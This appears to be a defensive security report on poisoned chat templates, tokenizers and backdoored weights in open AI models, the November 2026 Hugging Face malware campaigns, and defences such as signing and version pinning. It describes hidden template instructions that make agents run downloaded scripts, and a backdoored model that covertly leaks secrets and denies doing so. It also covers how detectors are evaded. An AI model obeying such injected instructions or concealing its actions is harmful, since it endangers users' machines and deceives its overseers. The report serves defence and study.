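Without the trigger, the attacker's success rate in AgentDojo never exceeded 0.008. In Agent Security Bench, GPT-OSS-20B chose the malicious tool in 15% of episodes without the trigger, so the template doesn't account for all of the model's 33.5% rate with the trigger.

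All three models completed fewer ordinary AgentDojo tasks with the altered template, even when the trigger was absent. The largest drop was 7.4 percentage points. Fogel and colleagues attribute the drops to variation between runs, which is plausible because a template that produces exactly the same prompt can't affect the result.

Qwen3-8B carried out the attack less often in AgentDojo, but the researchers found that it rarely refused. This model writes out its reasoning before it acts. In about 46% of the failed attacks, it reasoned only about the user's task, not the hidden instruction. In another 28%, it ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning. In 15%, it tried to follow the instruction but got the attacker's account number wrong.

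The comparison also wasn't quite fair, because the hidden instruction for the other two models contained a ready-to-run tool command, while Qwen3-8B had to work out the command itself. The researchers expect that a ready-made command would close much of the gap. They didn't test this, but the way Qwen3-8B failed gives little reason to think it is safe.

Both tests come with optional defences against malicious instructions in emails and web pages. These mostly failed, because the template's instruction appears to come from the operator. One defence cut the attacker's success rate with Mistral-8B from 0.830 to 0.362, but the agent then completed none of its ordinary tasks.

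An operator can also use the template's privileged position for protection. Fogel and colleagues wrote templates that label everything a user types as untrusted. These templates and a cautious system prompt together raised seven models' refusal rate for malicious requests by an average of about 12 percentage points. The benefit was uneven, and the Llama model did better with the system prompt alone. Such templates guard only against malicious users, so they can't help if the attacker wrote the template.

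### The stranger who repackages a model

Someone who can only publish files can carry out this attack. The attacker downloads another company's model, changes the template and uploads the result. They need little skill beyond editing text, and no access to the training data, the developer's account or the victim's computers.

The repackager is a kind of look-alike publisher, but has an easier time than most because users are accustomed to getting the GGUF version of a famous model from a volunteer they have never heard of. A repackager therefore doesn't need to impersonate anyone, the way the uploader of the fake Privacy Filter impersonated OpenAI. By April 2026, according to Fogel and colleagues, Hugging Face had more than 1.8 million GGUF files in about 180,000 repositories, with 3,130 distinct chat templates among them.

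Repackagers also have honest reasons to change a template, such as adapting it to a particular program or fixing mistakes in the original, so a difference from the developer's version isn't suspicious by itself.

Even a user who checks the template may see the wrong one. Pillar Security (2025) reported that an attacker could make a repository's web page display a clean template while the downloaded file contained a malicious one. Hugging Face replied that this was a display issue and not a vulnerability. LM Studio, which makes a program for running models locally, replied that users are responsible for reviewing the models they download and deciding whether to trust them.

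The method also works on formats other than GGUF. Models in those formats usually store the same kind of template in a separate file, which is easier to find and read.

### The campaigns of November 2026

Until late 2026, the evidence for poisoned templates came mainly from researchers' own tests. On 26 November, a researcher scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious ones, which users had downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. All five came from two accounts and offered models advertised as "uncensored". Düzgün (2026) published the results through Malspark, a security project, in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*.

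The first account, Mir2k, uploaded two models that combined a poisoned template with ordinary malware. The attacker attached a Windows program to the end of each GGUF file. Loaders read only the parts of the file that its header lists, so they ignored the program and the model worked normally. To get the program to run, the attacker used the template to instruct the model to begin every answer with a one-line PowerShell command. If a user copied and ran the command, it extracted the program from the model file and started it.

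The program was a remote access trojan, which gives an attacker control of a computer. According to *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (Cornelißen, 2026), it could steal saved browser passwords, record keystrokes, watch through the webcam and mine cryptocurrency while the computer was idle. It also targeted two cryptocurrency wallets.

Mir2k uploaded the models with clean templates on 22 and 24 November and changed the templates on 26 November, so anyone who inspected them before then would have found nothing wrong. According to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026), the account had also created 12 empty repositories, some named after expected models that didn't exist yet. The attacker was presumably reserving names that users would soon search for.

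The second account, timdedid, targeted AI agents. It published three identical copies of a small Qwen3 model. If the user's message contained the words "What is", the template inserted a false system instruction telling any agent with access to PowerShell to download and run a script. Those words are so common that the instruction would be inserted often, which may be what the attacker wanted. Düzgün couldn't recover the script, so what it did is unknown.

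Nobody knows how many computers either campaign infected. The headline of Düzgün's report refers to more than 2,400 victims, but the text points out that Hugging Face counts downloads and not people. Loading one of the models wasn't enough to cause an infection either:

- Mir2k's victims had to run the line that the model printed, and anyone who downloaded the file before 26 November had the trojan without the template that prompted its use.
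- timdedid's victims had to be running an agent with permission to use PowerShell, and the model had to obey. It had only 1.7 billion parameters, and in Fogel and colleagues' tests the smallest models were among the less obedient.

Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November, when Cornelißen checked. *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the download count had reached at least 2,807 by then. A copy of one timdedid model was still available from Ollama's own model library, and the copy's page showed 173 downloads.

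In both campaigns, the attackers changed what a model wrote to infect a machine. Mir2k's attacker had to do this because a GGUF loader wouldn't run the hidden program, so the attacker used the altered answer to persuade the user to run it.

### What three surveys counted as malicious

Two other surveys looked for poisoned templates on Hugging Face and reached different totals, mainly because they were looking for different things.

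In *Trust at Inference Time*, James Hodgkinson of Splunk, which makes data analysis software, examined about 156,000 GGUF models listed in January 2026 and found no concerning chat templates. He treated a template as concerning if the version inside the file differed significantly from the one the repository displayed, especially if it added instructions that users couldn't see. The differences he found were matters of style or adjustments for particular programs.

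*Canary*, an undated audit, found 24 dangerous templates among more than 130,000. Twenty tried to run code on the user's computer, and four altered the model's answers. One of the four inserted a link and told the model not to mention the hidden instructions.

| Survey | What it examined | What it looked for or flagged | Number found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodgkinson | Templates in about 156,000 GGUF models | Undisclosed differences from the displayed template | None judged malicious |
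| *Canary* | More than 130,000 templates | Code that could run on the computer, or logic that secretly alters answers | 24 templates |
| Düzgün | 3.27 million repositories, including templates and data hidden at the end of GGUF files | Templates used to get malware or an unknown script running | 5 repositories |

Canary's 20 code-running templates would fail to run their code in an up-to-date program. JFrog, a software security company, says the only publicly known flaw that lets a GGUF template run code is in versions of the llama-cpp-python library before 0.2.72. The developers fixed it in May 2024. A survey of working attacks could therefore reasonably leave these templates out.

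Canary also didn't establish what the uploaders intended. Its page reports "24 malicious templates" and no false positives, but further down describes the findings as "risk indicators", not verdicts. The repository with the hidden link has "test" in its name, which suggests an experiment. Researchers do upload such files. Fogel and colleagues put several poisoned models on Hugging Face to see whether its scanners would flag them. The scanners didn't, and the researchers then removed the models. A survey conducted while those models were online would have counted them as well.

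Hodgkinson could have missed an attack. He reduced the data to about 50 templates that seemed worth reading, whereas Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates a few months later. Some of the difference may come from how they each grouped near-identical templates, but he could have filtered out a poisoned one without reading it. His definition would also miss an attacker who put the same malicious template in the file and on the web page. And because his program downloaded only about the first 20 megabytes of each file, it couldn't have detected a trojan attached to the end.

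His finding doesn't conflict with Düzgün's, because the November campaigns began ten months after his data. Düzgün's scan covered 226,310 GGUF repositories, according to Faisal, so the five malicious ones amount to about one in 45,000. That makes poisoned templates rare, at least among those that a scanner can recognise. A scanner can recognise an open instruction for an agent to download a script much more easily than an instruction to give slightly worse answers about a single company.

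## Why routine checks miss changes outside the weights

Suppose a company's engineers check a downloaded model before putting it into service. They compare the hash of the weights with the published one, verify the signature, scan for malware, run a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and review the program that loads the model. A model with a poisoned chat template can pass all five checks, each for a different reason.

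### What each check reads

A matching hash shows that the company has the same file as whoever published the hash, but that file may have been bad from the start. The hash of a weights file also covers only that file, so when a model comes as a folder, someone with write access can replace the tokenizer, the template or the configuration file, and the hash will still match.

A GGUF file holds the template and tokenizer along with the weights, so a hash of the whole file covers all of them. But converting a model to GGUF produces a new file, whose hash can't match the developer's hash of the original weights. The only hash to compare it with may come from the volunteer who made the conversion. If that volunteer is the attacker, the published hash will match the poisoned file.

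A signature shows that a file hasn't changed since the holder of a particular key signed it. The signer may have included the whole folder or only the weights. A valid signature also doesn't show that the signer was honest or in control of the release, and LiteLLM's malicious October release had one. Fogel and colleagues say people redistribute GGUF files without signatures or records of how they were made, so there is often no signature to verify.

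A malware scan looks for known malicious code and for features that could run code. Hugging Face applied four kinds of scan to the poisoned models that Fogel and colleagues uploaded. One compared files with known malware, one looked for unsafe pickle contents, one from Protect AI analysed the model format, and one from JFrog looked for vulnerabilities in binary files. None flagged the models, because the templates contained only ordinary template commands and some English text. To distinguish a harmful instruction from a harmless one, a scanner must interpret what the text means. Language models can attempt this, which is presumably why the makers of Hades wrote text to deter them.

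Code review works only if someone submits the change, a reviewer understands it, and the reviewed code is the code that runs. In March, LiteLLM's public source stayed clean while users installed code that differed from it. A company may also review its own loading program line by line but never open the template that came with the model.

Of the five checks, only the benchmark tests behaviour. It can detect a fault in any file the running model uses, but only if the test uses the same files as the finished service and the fault shows up in ordinary answers.

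The table shows what each check can reveal when the weights are in a file of their own.

| Artifact | Hash of the weights | Signature | Malware scan | Benchmark | Code review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Any change from the published file | Any change since signing | Code hidden in the file, not learned behaviour | Faults that appear without a trigger | Nothing, since people can't read the numbers |
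| Loader code and packages | Nothing | Changes to signed files | Code that the scanner recognises as malicious | Effects on ordinary answers | Suspicious source code, if someone reads it |
| Configuration file | Nothing | Changes, if the signature covers it | Little, unless the scanner checks which functions it names | Broad effects, if the test uses the file | The edit, if the company's rules require review |
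| Tokenizer | Nothing | Changes, if the signature covers it | Little | Broad effects, if the test uses the file | The edit, if someone compares versions |
| Chat template | Nothing | Changes, if the signature covers it | Little, unless the scanner reads templates | An effect only if the test uses the template and meets the trigger | The added lines, if someone opens the file |

### The argument in four steps

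The case for a blind spot outside the weights goes like this:

1. Routine checks concentrate on the weights and on known malicious code.
2. People treat the surrounding artifacts as inert settings.
3. Those artifacts can control what the model does.
4. So an attacker can change the model's behaviour through them and still pass the checks.

The first premise is true of hashes and malware scans almost by definition, though a hash shows only which weights the company has, not what they do. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) notes that a company may deploy an open model without screening its weights for hidden behaviour. The premise is less certain for signatures, benchmarks and code review, which can cover more files if a company sets them up that way. Outsiders can see Hugging Face's scans, but they mostly can't see what companies check internally.

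There is good evidence that the second premise held, at least until recently. Fogel and colleagues found that Hugging Face's scans treated the template as trusted configuration, and LM Studio told Pillar Security that users were responsible for reviewing models. Even security specialists can overlook these files. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) divides a language model into weights and code, and mentions metadata only as a place where someone might hide malware. A template that contains no malware but changes the model's answers doesn't fit either category. But the habit of overlooking templates can change. Pillar Security has released a free scanner for GGUF templates, and Düzgün found the November campaigns by scanning templates.

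The third premise is the best supported. Changing one template cut the average accuracy of 18 models from about 90% to 15%, and a settings file could make three companies' libraries run an attacker's code. We hardly need an experiment for tokenizers, because whoever controls the conversion from numbers to text controls what the user reads.

However, checks that concentrate on the weights might still catch a change elsewhere. A badly scrambled tokenizer would ruin the model's benchmark scores, and a signature over the whole folder would expose any file that someone replaced after signing. A change will pass if every check either leaves out the altered file or examines it only when the change has no effect. Conditional changes, such as a template with a trigger, are the most likely to pass in this way.

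### Why a benchmark can miss a poisoned template

A benchmark may never run the altered template. Some test programs supply their own template so that they can put the same question to many models in the same form. A company can also miss a poisoned template by testing the developer's original release and then deploying a volunteer's GGUF conversion that contains a different template.

Even if the test program uses the supplied template, the benchmark can miss the change because no question contains the trigger. The altered template then produces the same prompt as the clean one, so the model's answers show no sign of the alteration.

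Unlike a backdoor in a template, a backdoor in the weights can change benchmark scores. For *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) trained roughly 800 backdoored models and compared them with clean models trained on the same data without the poison. Average accuracy on four standard benchmarks stayed within about 2.5% of the clean models'. But scores on one of the four, TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, moved by up to 10% in some models, so an unusual result there could be a warning.

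The chance of meeting a trigger by accident is easy to calculate. If the trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of prompts, and the test uses *n* prompts drawn independently, the chance of missing it every time is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Suppose the trigger occurs in 1 of 10,000 prompts and the company uses 1,000 test prompts:

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.905

The company has about a 90% chance of never meeting the trigger. To have a 95% chance of meeting it at least once, the company needs enough prompts to bring the chance of missing it down to 5%:

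*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − 1/10,000) ≈ 29,956

That is about 30,000 prompts. Dividing three by the trigger's frequency gives this estimate, so a trigger in one of a million prompts would take about three million.

A backdoor can go undetected even when a test includes its trigger. A test of 30,000 prompts would contain three triggered ones on average. If the backdoor made the model get all three wrong, its score would fall by 0.01 percentage points. For a model that answers 90% of questions correctly, the statistical uncertainty in the score is about 0.17 points, 17 times as large as that drop. Someone would have to read the individual answers to find the backdoor, and might still miss it, because the wrong answers in Fogel and colleagues' experiment were plausible.

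The calculation also overstates the benchmark's chance of catching a trigger, because it assumes that test prompts resemble the prompts people will use. One of Fogel and colleagues' triggers was "make it production ready", a phrase that programmers type but general-knowledge tests don't contain, so *p* is zero for those tests and adding questions doesn't help. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites attacks on the weights that are triggered instead by further training, or by several short strings appearing at different points in a conversation.

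Routine checks can also miss a change whose trigger is very common. The trigger in timdedid's templates was "What is", which almost any question-and-answer benchmark would contain, but the hidden instruction was for agents with access to PowerShell. A multiple-choice test doesn't give the model that tool, and a scorer that records only whether answers are right wouldn't show an attempt to use it.

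An attacker can also poison benchmarks. Developers sometimes train on published test questions, either directly or by using them as examples for writing new ones. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes an experiment with MMLU, a popular knowledge test, in which 5% of the questions carried a trigger. Models trained directly on the poisoned test improved their score on it by at least 40% with each of the four triggers tested. The backdoor then worked on 86.4% of new triggered inputs when the trigger was a set of invisible characters, and on 99.2% when it was the topic of AI. The same training produced both the backdoor and the higher score, so a company that chose models by their scores would have favoured the poisoned ones.

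These tests all begin after the model has loaded. Code in a pickle file, a hijacked package or a repository's own Python files may run during loading. By the time the benchmark starts, this code may have copied the passwords on the test machine, and the model can still score very well. The code can also leave the model unchanged during a test. Trail of Bits' Sleepy Pickle demonstration checked the computer's time zone before altering the weights, so a tester outside the targeted time zone would have examined a normal model.

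### A trojan in the weights

A serious objection to focusing so much on the surrounding artifacts is that backdoors in the weights can pass the same five checks and are harder to find, because nobody can read the weights. On this view, a company that starts reading its templates has dealt with only the easy part of the problem.

*Model-as-a-Trojan* (Haryati and Zychlinski, 2026) is the best recent example supporting the objection. Haryati and Zychlinski, who work at JFrog, one of the companies whose scanners Hugging Face uses, trained a small set of additional weights for Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. With these weights, if the model can use a shell, a tool for running commands on a computer, it begins the conversation by running one command. The command reads a secret from the settings of the environment where it runs, where companies often put passwords and access keys,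 and sends it out in DNS queries, as the fake torchtriton package did. The model then answers the user's question normally and doesn't mention what it did.

The trigger is the presence of the tool, in this case a shell, so nobody has to type a special phrase. People who test a downloaded model in an ordinary chat window don't give it a shell, so they see a harmless assistant. Running more tests of this kind doesn't help, because even a million chat prompts without a shell would all miss the trigger.

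Haryati and Zychlinski tested the model in 45 combinations of tool format and working conditions. It did what they had trained it to do in all 45, which included running the command but sending nothing when there was no secret to steal, and staying silent when it had no shell. The original Qwen3-8B never attempted the theft in 24 comparison runs. Other results show how little a user would have to go on:

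- System prompts that told the model not to run start-up commands failed to stop it in all 20 trials.
- When the researchers asked the model what it had run, it never revealed the command in ten trials.
- Behind a firewall that blocked everything except DNS, the secret still got out in five of six tool formats.
- The altered model solved 12 of 12 ordinary chat and coding tasks, against 11 of 12 for the original.

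The twelve tasks show that the model wasn't obviously damaged, but they are too few to show that its general ability is unchanged. The researchers tested only one model at one size, with a fake secret whose name they knew in advance. Training took about three hours on a single Apple computer, so someone who can publish a poisoned template can evidently publish poisoned weights with not much more effort.

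The extra weights were in safetensors format, so the file held no code for a malware scanner to find. The publisher could also supply a valid hash and signature. A hash check would catch the altered weights only if a company required an exact match with the weights that Qwen's developers released. A poisoned template can pass even that check, because the attacker leaves the developer's weights unchanged.

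### Compression that turns a model malicious

A model can also pass a test at full precision and misbehave after someone compresses its weights by rounding them. In *Mind the Gap*, Egashira, Staab and colleagues showed how an attacker can exploit the rounding in GGUF files.

As a simplified example, suppose a compressed format stores only whole numbers, so that 2.1 and 2.4 both become 2. An attacker first trains a malicious model and notes the rounded value of each weight. The attacker then trains the full-precision model to behave well again, but lets each weight move only within the range that rounds to the same value. The published model is harmless at full precision, but anyone who compresses it gets the malicious version.

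GGUF's real rounding methods are more complicated, and earlier attacks of this kind didn't work on them. Egashira and colleagues used the difference between each original weight and its compressed version to decide how far they could safely change the weight. They tested three models and nine types of GGUF compression. The compressed models behaved worse than the full-precision ones by 88.7 percentage points when the attack aimed to produce insecure code, 85.0 points when it aimed to insert chosen content, and 30.1 points when it aimed to make the model refuse harmless requests.

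In this attack, the attacker is whoever published the original model, and the volunteer who converts it may be honest. Benchmarking the original reveals nothing wrong. As with templates, the company tested a different file from the one it used. Testing the compressed version would at least run the malicious weights, and if the bad behaviour needs no trigger, a suitable test should reveal it.

### How well researchers can find backdoors in weights

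Microsoft's scanner, published in February 2026, is one of the more practical attempts. It relies on three peculiarities of backdoored models:

- When the trigger appears, the model pays attention to it almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and its output becomes unusually predictable.
- The model tends to have memorised the poisoned training examples, and can reproduce parts of them when someone prompts it with the special markers from its chat template.
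- An incomplete or slightly wrong version of the trigger often works too.

The scanner gets the model to produce memorised text, picks out suspicious strings and ranks them by how much they behave like triggers. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It found 36 of 41 backdoored models with no false alarms, according to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026).

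Microsoft says the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and doesn't call it a complete defence. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner recovered a working trigger in most cases but not all when used on six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies. Some models also leak very little of their poison. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with a backdoor about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 texts it produced without a prompt was related to the backdoor, and that text wouldn't have triggered it.

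Khilar tried to find the trigger without running the model. The method starts by subtracting the weights of a trusted original, *W*_ref, from those of the suspect model, *W*:

Δ*W* = *W* − *W*_ref

This difference contains everything that the later training changed. Khilar measures how strongly it acts on each token, on the theory that a model trained to detect a trigger will have changed most in how it processes the trigger's tokens. The raw scores are nearly useless, because any further training of the same model tends to amplify the same tokens. Khilar therefore compares each score with those from a few harmless fine-tuned models and looks for the token that stands out most. For a model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first among the 49,152 tokens in the vocabulary.

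The method identified a correct trigger token in all 14 ordinary backdoors, but only in two small models, one a version of the old GPT-2. The defender also needs the original weights and about five clean fine-tuned versions. An attacker who knows the method can defeat it. Khilar trained eight backdoored models with a penalty for producing the score the method looks for, and the method failed on all eight, whatever the strength of the penalty. The backdoors still worked as well as before.

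Evading a detector can make a backdoor easier to discover by accident. *CSO-LLM* (2026) presents a detector for models that sort text into categories, such as positive and negative reviews. An attacker could escape it entirely by choosing "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger for a positive verdict. But many other ordinary words of praise would then set off the backdoor too, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% for a neutral trigger.

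Hughes and colleagues gave the defender less help. The defender had no clean original to compare against and knew only what kind of bad behaviour to look for. Three methods that automatically search for suspicious prompts found general-purpose phrases that made the model misbehave, but never found the planted trigger. Trying about 24,000 tokens one at a time ranked the trigger first in 14 of 28 tests, but the researchers had added the trigger to the list. A real defender couldn't be sure the list contained it, especially if it was a long phrase. One group of their models had no trigger phrase and spoke badly of a particular person whenever he came up.

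Poisoning is harder to detect in larger models. Khilar cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean models perfectly at 1.5 billion parameters but did only slightly better than guessing at 7 billion. TrojAI, a US government research programme on hidden backdoors, likewise concluded that weight analysis works much less well on large, complex models. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026) recommends defences at every stage of the supply chain.

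Detection may also have a theoretical limit. Cryptographers have proved that for some kinds of neural network, an attacker who constructs the weights directly can plant a backdoor that no efficient test will find. These proofs don't cover today's language models, and Khilar cites an argument that backdoors planted through poisoned training data are easier to recover, because the model had to be able to learn them. For now, a detector can give good reason to reject a model, but it can't show that a model is clean. Tanveer says his own scanner is for deciding which models to investigate, not for approving them.

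### Files that people can read

Reading the other files is still useful, even though the objection is right that weights are the harder problem. A model with clean weights and a poisoned template would pass every weight detector described above.

A chat template is text, and it always turns the same conversation into the same prompt. Fogel and colleagues wrote a program that extracts the template from a GGUF file. It compares the template line by line with the one the model's developer published, so a hidden instruction shows up as extra lines. Fogel calls the barrier to finding these backdoors "not technical but practical". Configuration files are usually short enough to compare the same way. A tokenizer's vocabulary is too long for a person to read, but a program can list the entries that differ.

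Comparing weights tells a defender much less than comparing templates or settings. Legitimate fine-tuning can change billions of weights, and a list of those changes doesn't show what they do. Defenders therefore miss changes to templates and settings mainly because they don't check them, whereas they can miss changes to weights also because the known methods for checking them are limited.

Comparing templates is difficult because many companies change them for good reasons, such as adding their own instructions. Fogel and colleagues think flagging every difference would produce too many false alarms to be practical on a large scale. They suggest scanning for the typical structure of a backdoor instead, but admit that an attacker who expects such a scan can disguise the backdoor. A small company that uses three models can probably have someone read every difference, but that isn't feasible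 for a hub with 180,000 GGUF repositories.

Comparing a download with the original can't reveal tampering when the attacker controls the original. If an insider at the developer adds a hidden instruction to the official template, every download will match it. A changed training setting is even harder for outsiders to catch. Suppose an engineer cuts the number of refusal examples by changing a 5 to 0.5. Anyone on the team could read that line, but users of the model may never receive the file that contains it. They get only the weights that the training run produced. Those weights are the original, and they are also the form in which the change is hardest to inspect. A colleague could catch the change before the run, but only by comparing the setting with a record of the plan that the engineer can't edit.

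## Which defences stop which attackers

No defence in common use stops all five types of attacker. A measure that blocks a thief with a stolen password may not stop a stranger who publishes under their own name, or an employee whose job is to edit the file. Hardly anyone has measured how many real attacks these defences prevent, so the case for most of them depends on how they work and what would have happened in past incidents if they had been in place.

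### Fixing versions and hashes

Pinning a package to one exact version stops a hijacker's new release from installing automatically, which is why the March 2026 attack didn't affect LiteLLM's official Docker image. But a developer who pins a look-alike package, or a release that a hijacker published an hour earlier, will install the same malware every time.

A version number doesn't identify a fixed set of files either. Until July 2026, anyone who could publish a PyPI project could also add files to its old releases, and maintainers used this to support new versions of Python. An attacker with a stolen token could have added a malicious file to a release that users had trusted and pinned for years. *Releases now reject new files after 14 days* (2026) says PyPI's staff knew of no such attack, but PyPI now rejects new files for any release more than 14 days old. The rule doesn't stop an attacker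 with a stolen token from publishing a new version.

The rule causes little disruption. Only 56 of the 15,000 most popular packages had added a build for Python 3.14 more than 14 days after a release. Across all of PyPI, 1,295 projects had added a late file of some kind in about a year, according to the discussion *Restricting "open ended" releases on PyPI?*. Such projects now have to publish a new version instead.

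Users can protect themselves further by recording each file's hash, so that the installer refuses any other file. The same precaution works for build tools. The attackers who hijacked Trivy moved its version tags to malicious code, but a project that requested a commit by its hash would have kept the clean code.

The main drawback of pinning is that someone has to approve every update, including security fixes. Pinning can also increase exposure to malicious updates. *Pinning Is Futile* (He, Vasilescu and Kästner, 2025) simulated a year of updates to npm projects whose developers pinned only the packages they had chosen themselves, leaving unpinned the many others that those packages bring in. Exposure rose in projects with 498 or more dependencies in total, which made up about 26% of the GitHub repositories studied. The researchers attribute this to how npm chooses versions. It can install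 several versions of the same package when requirements conflict, whereas a Python environment normally holds only one, so the result may not apply to PyPI.

A lock file avoids the problem for a finished application by recording the exact version of every dependency, direct or indirect, but a package can't pass its lock file on to its users. In another simulation, pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen npm packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%.

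### Waiting before adopting a release

Both malicious LiteLLM releases were gone from PyPI within two hours. A company that waited a few days before installing new versions would have avoided them.

Since July 2026, Dependabot, GitHub's tool for proposing updates to a project's dependencies, has by default waited three days after a new version is released before proposing it. Security updates are exempt, according to GitHub's *Dependabot version updates introduce default package cooldown* (2026). The installers pip and npm offer similar settings.

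GitHub's *The case for a cooldown* cites a review of 21 widely reported attacks between 2018 and 2026, and says a delay could have filtered out most of the short-lived malicious releases. For example, researchers discovered the malicious versions of Axios, a JavaScript library, after roughly three hours, according to Datadog Security Labs. The estimate was made in hindsight and favours delays, because the review can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

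Waiting before installing a new release works whenever somebody raises the alarm before the wait ends, however the attacker got in. The October attacker took over LiteLLM's build system, but security companies spotted the malware within minutes. GitHub warns that waiting does little against dormant backdoors, sabotage by maintainers or compromised build systems, which is too pessimistic about build systems.

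Delays would probably be somewhat less effective, but not useless, if everybody used them. Nobody would be infected early enough to warn the others, as a user whose computer froze did in March. But companies that scan new packages can still give a warning before anyone is infected, as they did in October.

Waiting before installing new releases doesn't stop a look-alike that has been on a registry for a month, because that is longer than any reasonable delay. It also doesn't stop an insider from editing a company's own files, since those edits never go through a registry. Waiting also postpones ordinary bug fixes.

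*An Exploratory Study of Dependabot Cooldown Adoption in Open-Source GitHub Projects* (Tanaka, Tsuchida and colleagues, 2026) found that 135 of 1,462 popular repositories using Dependabot (9.2%) had set a delay by the end of April 2026. The usual delay was seven days, and none of the 135 had dropped delays entirely. These figures predate the three-day default, so the number of projects using a delay should be much higher now. The study didn't measure whether the delays prevented any infections.

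### Signing every file in a model folder

The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) publishes a standard called OpenSSF Model Signing. The signer records every file in a model's folder, with its hash, in a manifest and then signs the manifest. If someone later changes the template, tokenizer or configuration file, verification fails.

*Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) found that an attack through templates and metadata gets past partial signing, such as signing only the weights. Signing the whole bundle and checking the signature when the model runs would prevent the attack, but people rarely do this on open model hubs.

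Some large developers now sign their models. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its catalogue, and Cohere's *Securing AI supply chains* (2025) announced signatures for all its Command models on Hugging Face. IBM signs its Granite models but still calls the feature experimental. Fewer users seem to check these signatures. According to Kliukovkin's *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), companies that want to enforce signatures when they download a model into service still have to do so manually.

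A signature stops a hijacker who has stolen the password to a hub account but not the signing key. A look-alike publisher can still validly sign their own files. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* says its signing library also accepts self-signed certificates, which anyone can create. Users therefore have to check who signed the files as well as whether the signature is valid, and IBM's instructions specify which identity to require. A hub can do part of this checking, and OpenSSF describes one that verifies signatures automatically and lets only authorised people sign for an organisation.

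Insiders are harder to stop with signing, because they may hold the key or control the program that signs. Signing also can't protect against poisoned training data, since the developer will unknowingly sign the backdoored weights.

Checking a model need not delay its delivery much. Kliukovkin measured an increase of less than 0.1% in delivery time when a program hashed the model during the download, compared with up to 53% when it read the files again afterwards. Conversions are a bigger problem, because every transformation of a model requires new hashes and a new signature, as *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes. Kliukovkin's design also checks the files only once, so an operator who can run commands in the serving environment could change them afterwards.

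### Build records and publishing without stored passwords

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a file was built. According to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), the record covers who or what ran the build, the build's instructions and settings, and the hashes of its dependencies. PyPI accepts these records and a simpler type of its own, according to deps.dev's *Introducing PyPI digital attestation support*. When a project builds its package on a service such as GitHub, the signed record can link the file to a repository, a build workflow and a particular commit, according to PyPI (2024).

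In March, LiteLLM's attacker uploaded packages directly instead of building them with LiteLLM's own workflow, so users who required a build record from that workflow could have rejected them. In October the attacker used the genuine workflow, so a record of that build would have been accurate. A program that checked only whether the record was valid would have accepted the package, though someone who read the recorded build instructions might have spotted the extra hyphen in the source code's address.

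Trusted publishing replaces the password that the March attacker needed with a short-lived credential that PyPI gives the build workflow. The project should also delete its old tokens, since a thief could still use them. Together these steps stop many hijackers, but not one who can change the workflow. Trusted publishing also doesn't stop look-alike publishers, who can use it for their own packages, or insiders, who may be entitled to start a release. The main drawbacks are that the project has to set it up and depend on a supported build service.

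According to PyPI (2025), more than 50,000 projects had adopted trusted publishing by the end of 2025, and they accounted for over 20% of the year's uploads. That year, 17% of uploads came with signed build or publishing records. Hugging Face (2026) introduced a similar way to publish models in June.

ReversingLabs, a security company, reports that detections of malware on PyPI fell by 43% in 2025 and links the drop to mandatory two-factor login and trusted publishing. The timing alone doesn't prove that these defences caused the drop. The company also says attackers were moving to less protected sites, and trusted publishing can't block malware that people upload to their own projects.

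### Loading in an isolated environment

A company can open a new model on a machine with no passwords, customer data or network connection. Malware in a pickle file or package then has nothing valuable to steal and can't send anything out, whichever type of attacker wrote it.

The isolation has to be thorough, since Haryati and Zychlinski's model could usually leak its secret through a firewall that allowed only DNS. Malware can do nothing harmful during a test and act later, so the finished service should also run with as few permissions as possible. Restricting access is difficult for an agent that needs the internet to do its job. Large models also need a second set of expensive hardware for testing.

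Program developers can isolate a template by restricting the code it can run, but this doesn't correct the model's answers. Fogel and colleagues point out that a poisoned template needs only ordinary template commands to insert its instruction.

A narrower measure is to stop packages from running code during installation. GitHub says version 12 of npm turns off install scripts by default. Blocking code at installation wouldn't have stopped the LiteLLM malware, which ran later, when Python started. No one appears to have measured how often isolation has contained attacks on AI systems.

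### Comparing files with the originals

Comparing a download's template and settings with the original maker's catches a dishonest repackager, and a hijacker who changed those files, but not an insider at the maker or anyone who altered only the weights. The check mainly takes staff time, because someone has to decide which differences are legitimate.

A company can use the same method against its own insiders. Each time a service starts, a program can compare the service's prompt, template and settings with the last approved copy. The engineers who edit the working files must not be able to edit that copy.

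### Requiring a second person's approval

To defend against insiders, Natanzi and Tang recommend approval procedures, separation of duties, access control, audit logs and careful key management. Two-person approval works only if it covers prompts, data lists and settings as well as program code. The engineer who changes a 5 to 0.5 in a training configuration would then need a colleague to approve the change. The colleague might miss it too, so it helps if the approval page also shows how many refusal examples the run would use.

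The second approval has to come from a different person. LiteLLM's October attacker used another engineer's stolen token to give it. At xAI, someone bypassed the review of Grok's prompt, and the company then promised stricter checks. The reviewer may also be the insider, or may work for the person who wants the change. Likewise, an AI agent that can write code shouldn't control an account that can approve it.

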